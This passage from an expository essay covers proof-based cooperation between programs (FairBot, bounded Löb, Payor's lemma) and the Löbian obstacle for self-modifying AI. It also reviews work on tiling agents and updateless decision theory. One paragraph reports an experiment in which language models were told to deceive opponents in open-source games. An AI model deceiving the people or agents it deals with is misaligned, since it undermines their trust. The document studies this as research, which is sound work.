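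The page's worked example also contains an error. It matches FairBot, there called φ, against an agent ψ that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The equations are φ(ψ) ↔ □ψ(φ) and ψ(φ) ↔ ¬□φ(ψ), so ψ(φ) ↔ ¬□□ψ(φ). Arbital correctly gives a fixed point for ψ(φ) that simplifies to ¬□□⊥, but then calls it arithmetically false. It is true, because PA does not prove □⊥. φ(ψ) is false, because it is equivalent to □⊥. So ψ cooperates, FairBot defects, and FairBot gets 3 points.

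(The page also defines an agent's level in two ways, by the agents it refers to and by its number of nested boxes. FairBot has level 0 on the first definition and 1 on the second.)

### Is there a best agent?

Arbital says that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, which would mean that it never does worse. The following agent is a counterexample:

Z(x) ↔ □x(CB)

Z cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot provably does, so Z cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates too, and each gets 2 points. PrudentBot, however, cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □²⊥. Z therefore cooperates with PrudentBot if and only if □³⊥, which is false, so Z defects. PrudentBot cooperates with Z if and only if □⁴⊥, which is also false, so it defects too, and each gets 1 point.

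Barasz and colleagues observe that for any two modal agents that treat some modal agent differently, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, simply by checking for the behaviour that distinguishes them. Their example is TrollBot, TB(x) ↔ □x(DB), which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. An agent must therefore give up a point against DefectBot to gain TrollBot's cooperation. Arbital leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It does not, because TB(TB) ↔ □TB(DB) ↔ □□⊥.

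JustBot cooperates with x if PA proves that x cooperates with FairBot, regardless of what x does to JustBot. A program can exploit JustBot by checking for FairBot's exact code and cooperating only with that code. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents cannot distinguish it from FairBot. The two would therefore rank equally under a standard of optimality that counts only modal opponents.

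The third obstacle is delay. For each number K, WaitFairBot (W) is the agent

W(x) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → x(W))

Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof because the full version was too long for the paper, but the proof is short if we use rank tables. Let M be such an agent.

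1. At ranks 0 to K, the first half of W's definition is false, so W defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does.
2. M's choice at any rank depends only on its opponent's choices at lower ranks. So at rank K, M treats W exactly as it treats DefectBot.
3. M defects against DefectBot at all sufficiently high ranks. If K is large enough, M therefore defects against W at rank K.
4. Every rank above K sees rank K, where ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true and M(W) is false. The box in W's definition therefore fails, and W defects at these ranks too.

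A more patient FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) does achieve mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot, but it fails against a slower one.

None of this rules out every standard of optimality, and the paper lists the question as open. The writer of an unsigned comment below Arbital's page is more pessimistic, saying that the evidence points away from "any deeply useful form of optimality" in modal combat. The writer had moved on to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time, and still valued modal combat as an illustration of a few basic ideas in decision theory, but no longer as an essential part of MIRI's research.

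### Proof searches with a limit

The agents so far could always tell whether PA proves a sentence, which no program can do. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. FairBotₖ searches through all proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates.

What happens when FairBotₖ plays itself? Each copy seems to wait for the other until both run out of proofs and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. For large k, both copies cooperate. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k characters. In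 the case that FairBotₖ needs, the theorem is:

> **Bounded Löb theorem.** If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k₀ such that it proves p(k) for all k > k₀.

Here p(k) is the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". The hypothesis holds because FairBotₖ is defined to cooperate whenever p(k) has a proof within the limit.

The proof of the theorem follows the ordinary one, with the addition of a character count. Writing the number k takes only about log k characters, so applying a general result to a particular k adds little length. Most of the extra length comes from the bounded form of D3, where the system has to prove that a proof of a certain length exists. Critch argues that in a sensibly designed system, the length of this second proof is roughly proportional to that of the original. The total length then grows like log k, so it fits within the limit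 of k characters for large enough k.

Critch extends the result to programs that differ from each other. Two programs cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, each allows extra characters for the length of its opponent's code, and their limits on proof length are high enough. The theorem does not establish how high the limits must be. A naive search through all texts of k characters also takes time exponential in k, so bounded agents are computable but hardly practical.

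Critch also answers an objection from causal decision theory, which judges an act by its causal effects. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, printing "defect" would have no effect on the other machine, so it might seem that each FairBot misses an easy gain by cooperating. Critch replies that no program can obtain that gain, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

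*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes bounded agents of this kind in Lean 4. It also settles an open problem about the match between FairBotₖ, which it calls DupocBot, and its mirror image CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Without length limits, a rank table shows that FairBot cooperates only if □⊥ and its opponent only if ¬□⊥, so FairBot wins 3 to 0. With limits, this reasoning no longer applies directly, because PA can prove that a bounded search fails, though perhaps only with a long proof, so Duclaux and colleagues prove the outcome another way. Some of their Lean theorems remain conditional on an open question about proof length.

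### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter proof that such programs cooperate. Andrew Critch published it in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

> **Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
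4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Payor's Lemma can be proved without the diagonal lemma or D3. Critch estimates that proving cooperation with it takes about a third as many lines as going through a proof of Löb's theorem. The approach also extends easily to groups. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates", and let each member cooperate if it can prove □E → E, where □E means that every member can prove E. Then □(□E → E) → E holds by construction, and the lemma gives E.

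For provability in PA, the lemma offers simplicity but no added strength. Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the lemma's hypothesis is equivalent to that of Löb's theorem. Payor came close to this conclusion in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), admitting near the end that the core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem".

DefectBot causes the same difficulty for a Payor-style FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If p is the sentence that this FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, then p ↔ □(□p → ⊥), and the rank table shows that p is equivalent to □⊥. So the FairBot defects, but PA cannot prove that it does. A Payor-style PrudentBot would again need the consistency axiom of PA+1 to check how its opponent treats a defector.

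Payor's lemma may be more useful where the box means something other than proof, since it relies on only two rules. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because the choice between PA and PA+1 can decide the outcome, even for a reasoner who is confident in both. Löb's theorem also fits badly with probabilities, because someone can be nearly sure that their estimate of x is accurate while thinking x unlikely. Demski hopes that Payor's lemma will carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he hasn't yet found a decision procedure that uses it.

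### Programs that simulate or guess

Several designs are said to cooperate robustly, but this would be of little use if they defected against one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares four of them. The first two are FairBot and PrudentBot. The third cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". The fourth, ε-grounded FairBot, uses no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each new simulation has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain of simulations eventually ends and both cooperate.

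The random cooperation has a price. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects against ε-grounded FairBot averages 1 + 2ε points. This exceeds the 2 points for cooperating if ε is more than ½, so ε has to stay below that. (Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which the limit is ⅔.)

All four designs cooperate with one another if PrudentBot's test is relaxed. Because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot, PrudentBot has to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. Löb's theorem also implies that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, because if PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot copies it. CliqueBot defects against all four.

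According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), simulation is more practical than searching for proofs, but the ε-grounded programs that rely on it do not work well with more than two players. Even with two, they cannot reach every outcome that programs comparing code can. Tennenholtz proved that, for programs that compare code, any achievable payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than the others could limit that player to. The paper generalises the ε-grounded design and recovers Tennenholtz's result when the programs share a source of random numbers. Without one, the generalised programs still reach a much wider range of outcomes than the ε-grounded programs.

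In another recent approach, language models read the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the class names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. In a second experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Models told to deceive did not score substantially better than their opponents.

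In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini wrote a program in response to its partner's code and then improved it using test results and scores. The programs quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games, but results were unstable in a task where two agents gather food on a grid. Both players receive the same payoff in the coordination games, so neither is tempted to defect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program that misreads its opponent can be exploited. FairBot is unexploitable because a sound proof system never proves a false statement about FairBot's opponent, a guarantee that is missing when a reader is right only 88% of the time.

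## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not simply trust a successor that reasons as it does?

FairBot can rely on its copy because a proof that FairBot cooperates makes it cooperate, which is all Löb's theorem needs. The "problem of self-trust" that Arbital mentions, by contrast, concerns whether PA can prove □A → A for sentences in general. Proving a sentence usually doesn't make it true, just as a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't hold the bridge up, so for most sentences PA has no similar way to prove □A → A.

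This second kind of self-trust matters to an agent that acts on proofs and can rewrite itself or build other agents. In *Tiling agents theory* (2016), Yudkowsky compares agents that build successors much like themselves to repeating tiles on a plane. A design "tiles" if its agents approve of building successors of the same design, and the simplest proof-based designs do not tile.

### The Löbian obstacle

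Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action b only if a formal system T proves b → G, meaning that b leads to the goal. The agent considers building a successor with the same goal, the same system and the same rule. There is a natural argument that this is safe:

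1. If the successor takes an action b, then T proves b → G.
2. Whatever T proves is true, so b does lead to the goal.
3. So whatever the successor does leads to the goal.

The agent can act on this argument only if T proves its conclusion. T can prove line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 is the reflection principle □(b → G) → (b → G), where □ means provability in T, and the agent needs it for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given b only if it already proves b → G. The agent could therefore approve the successor in this way only if it could already prove that every action the successor might take leads to the goal.

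If the agent could work out exactly what the successor will do, it could check each action and would not need line 2. But a successor is most useful when it finds solutions its builder has not thought of.

The obstacle also arises when the agent's goal is not all-or-nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that the suggestion's expected utility is at least that of the default. Anyone who trusts T can see that such an agent does at least as well as its default. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent would have to make the same argument within T, where it again lacks the reflection principle.

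We cannot solve the problem by adding the missing principles to T as axioms. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a system that contains all the reflection principles for itself, but such a system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows that the system would badly mislead the agent by proving that every available action is at least as good as the successor's default, which makes the default the worst policy possible.

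The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the machine cannot prove that a replacement using the same proof system is reliable. It also has trouble proving that any change is better than carrying on as before, because it cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so if the machine carried on unchanged, it might accept a faulty proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy.

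### A tower of systems

The obvious repair is to let each agent trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for every sentence that Tₙ might prove. (This makes the tower stronger than PA+n, whose levels add only a consistency axiom.)

An agent at level 3 can now build one at level 2. It knows that the successor takes an action b only if T₂ proves b → G, and T₃ proves that b → G is then true. One of the successor's possible actions is to build an agent at level 1, which can in turn build one at level 0. The sequence ends there because the tower has no weaker system for the agent at level 0 to give a successor. Fallenstein and Soares's example starts at level 7, which allows seven rewrites.

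Starting with a stronger proof system only postpones the end of the chain of successors. Each successor can also prove less than its builder could, so it will reject some actions that its builder would have recognised as safe. This makes the approach of little use to an agent that wants to improve itself.

### The procrastination paradox

Letting a system trust itself even a little more can be dangerous, as a simple example shows. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step. It presses unless it can prove that the button will be pressed even if it waits.

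If the agent trusts its own future proofs, it can reason that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since it trusts that whatever it proves is true, it concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases and that it can safely wait, so it does. At the next step it repeats the argument, and nobody ever presses the button.

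An agent that uses ordinary PA or set theory cannot go from "I have found a proof" to "it is true", so its argument for waiting fails and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how such a system avoids the procrastination paradox, and that any way round the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back. At least two attempts have brought it back. One, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, replaced proofs with probabilities, and Benja Fallenstein showed that it allows almost the same argument for waiting.

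### A line of successors without end

Fallenstein also found a more promising repair in 2013, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true things, in which each system proves reflection principles for the next. These principles cover only statements that every number has some property a calculation can check. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" is such a statement if the world is computable.

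An endless sequence of this kind can be built using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are far stronger than PA. Let C(n) be the sentence "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". By the diagonal lemma, there are systems U₀, U₁, U₂, … where Uₙ is PA with the extra axiom "if C(n), then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove each C(n) by calculation, so each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. As with PA+1 and PA, this is enough for reflection on "every number" statements.

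The systems are consistent for the following reason.

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let k be the first number for which C(k) is false. Then the extra axiom of Uₖ is trivially true, so Uₖ is consistent. This makes the axiom of Uₖ₋₁ true, so Uₖ₋₁ is consistent as well, and so on down to U₀. The systems after Uₖ are consistent for the same reason as Uₖ.
2. ZFC can carry out this argument. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, every Uₙ is consistent.
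3. If some Uₙ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by calculation. With step 2, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent ZFC.

So every Uₙ is consistent, which means all the extra axioms are true. An agent using U₀ can build one using U₁, which can build one using U₂, and so on indefinitely.

The restriction to "every number" statements also prevents procrastination. "Someone presses the button at some time" is an existence statement, so these systems do not let an agent infer it from a successor's proof. If each system also proved reflection for the next one's existence statements, agents using them could all put off pressing the button, each with a proof that a later agent will press it, and the systems would then have proved something false.

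The restricted form still covers a lot. Fallenstein and Soares apply it to an agent that adds up utilities between 0 and 1 over an infinite future, with weights that shrink so that the total stays finite. The agent has to prove that an action's total is at least the default's. This holds exactly when, for all times s and t, the action's weighted utility up to s, plus the most that could still come after s, is at least the default's weighted utility up to t. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers, a calculation can check any given pair of times. The agent can then approve an indefinite series of rewrites.

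They only sketch this result. Their basic theorem also requires the agent to prove some facts about its environment, for example that the successor's default will do at least as well as its own. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) proves a similar theorem, with simpler conditions, for environments structured as a particular kind of causal graph.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought the obstacle was the wrong place to start, and argued this with Fallenstein in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013). He wrote that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no algorithm can decide such facts for every program. An AI could choose successors that are easy to verify.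 For instance, it might sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between them, and check the resulting diagram mechanically.

Fallenstein replied that the obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, not from undecidability. The theorem blocks one particular argument, that a successor is safe because it acts only on proofs of safety. Undecidability means that no method works for all programs, but we can still verify plenty of useful ones. Steinhardt's methods verify a program by following what it does, for example by showing that a loop ends because a counter falls to zero. These methods don't help with the millionth descendant of today's AI, whose design will rest on principles that nobody yet understands. The first AI would need a general reason to expect that each generation will build only safe successors.

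Fallenstein added that Steinhardt was relying on such a reason himself when he suggested that an AI could require a proof of safety with every modification. This keeps the AI safe only if what it proves is true, and the AI cannot prove that about its own system.

Christiano agreed in the thread that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his probabilistic system, but he thought there was a real gap in our understanding, since no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

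Steinhardt mainly objected that the case for studying the obstacle was too abstract, and he asked for concrete examples. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, since nobody could write down a general AI. Fallenstein also granted that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning could ever make an AI confident enough to rewrite itself repeatedly. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) focuses on an AI that must keep its goals through billions of rewrites. An error rate of one in 100 billion per rewrite gives about a 99% chance of success over a billion rewrites. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to be that sure about situations too different from the present to test.

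(Muehlhauser put to Fallenstein another idea of Steinhardt's, to use martingales, random processes that can keep the total risk low over very long periods. Fallenstein thought that this would permit slightly larger risks at some steps, but that most steps would still need extreme confidence.)

Fallenstein was right about the logic. Program verification works when a program's behaviour can be traced, and the obstacle arises when that behaviour depends on what a future search for proofs will find. Toy models can't establish whether a real AI would have to justify its successors by this kind of argument.

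### From proofs to probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem constrains a probabilistic reasoner much less. PA cannot prove any sentence unprovable, so it can never establish □A → A by ruling out a proof of A. But a probabilistic reasoner can be confident that A is false and that it will never come to believe A. It can then be confident in "if I come to believe A, A is true" without believing A.

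*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proves a positive result about self-trust. We can think of a logical inductor's probabilities as prices for bets on mathematical sentences, revised each day and set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The inductor trusts its later self in roughly the sense that, if it supposes its later self will give a sentence a probability above p, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about p. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so it may fail on any particular day. It also covers only beliefs, while an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's choices as well.

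In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study choices directly. They define trust between agents this way: one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two can be the same agent at different moments. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it knew which situation it would face. In one standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that takes the result into account refuses to pay on heads, because by then it would only lose money. Before the toss, however, it would have wanted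 to modify itself into an agent that pays, because such agents gain $45 on average. It therefore does not tile. A UDT agent pays without having to modify itself.

One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, it is easy to show that this version tiles, because for any policy that involves self-modification, an equally good policy produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent makes all its decisions in one computation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for that kind of trust under the name "Vingean principle".

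UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, chooses one action at a time, so it can be uncertain about its other choices and fail to coordinate with them. Suppose the agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, although green twice would be better. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so any proof that UDT 1.0 tiles has to assume that such cases don't arise.

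The main theorem of Demski and colleagues says that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The first assumption is that a self-modification can fix only one later choice and cannot trigger further modifications. Let m be an action that forces the agent's later self to choose c. The other four assumptions each justify one step of the proof:

1. The action m is worth exactly as much as an action that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, given that the later self chooses c anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
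2. That value is at most the value of the best pair of choices, one now (without self-modification) and one later.
3. The agent expects to do at least this well if it makes its best choice now and its later self makes "whichever choice belongs to the best pair", even though the agent does not know which choice that is. The paper calls this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that the choice its later self judges best is also the one that belongs to the best pair. This rules out cases like the two buttons.
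5. The agent is certain that its later self follows UDT 1.0, and so will in fact make the choice it judges best. The condition about the later self can therefore be dropped, which leaves the value of the best choice now.

So m is no better than the best action that modifies nothing. The agent concludes this without predicting what its later self will do, as the Vingean principle requires.

Step 3 lets the agent rely on a choice that it knows only by description, as the reflection principle did for agents that act on proofs. Löb's theorem does not rule out this assumption, but it is a strong one, because the agent must know or overestimate the value of its later choice before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle.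 The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, which a realistic theory would need to handle without paradox.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption in step 3 by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow through the rest of the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. For the agent to tile in the long run, ε must shrink towards zero for all the self-modifications the agent considers as it learns.

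Logical inductors might supply an agent that learns in this way, but they do not fit easily with UDT, because a UDT agent defers to what it would have wanted at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that ignores its early beliefs where later information is better. A variation on the coin example illustrates this. Suppose the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT uses them and pays when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the payment depends on what the agent would do on average across all the practice tosses it might have seen, UDT ignores them and always pays. It is still unclear how to get similar behaviour when the new information comes from further thinking, because it is hard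 to say what counts as an observation in that case.

According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, the group behind the paper has continued its weekly meetings. In a project for the research training programme MATS, described on the MATS page *Abram Demski*, Demski sets UDT aside and returns to agents that update on what they learn. The project represents the progress of human science and philosophy with one logical inductor and the progress of AI with another, to study when one should trust the other.
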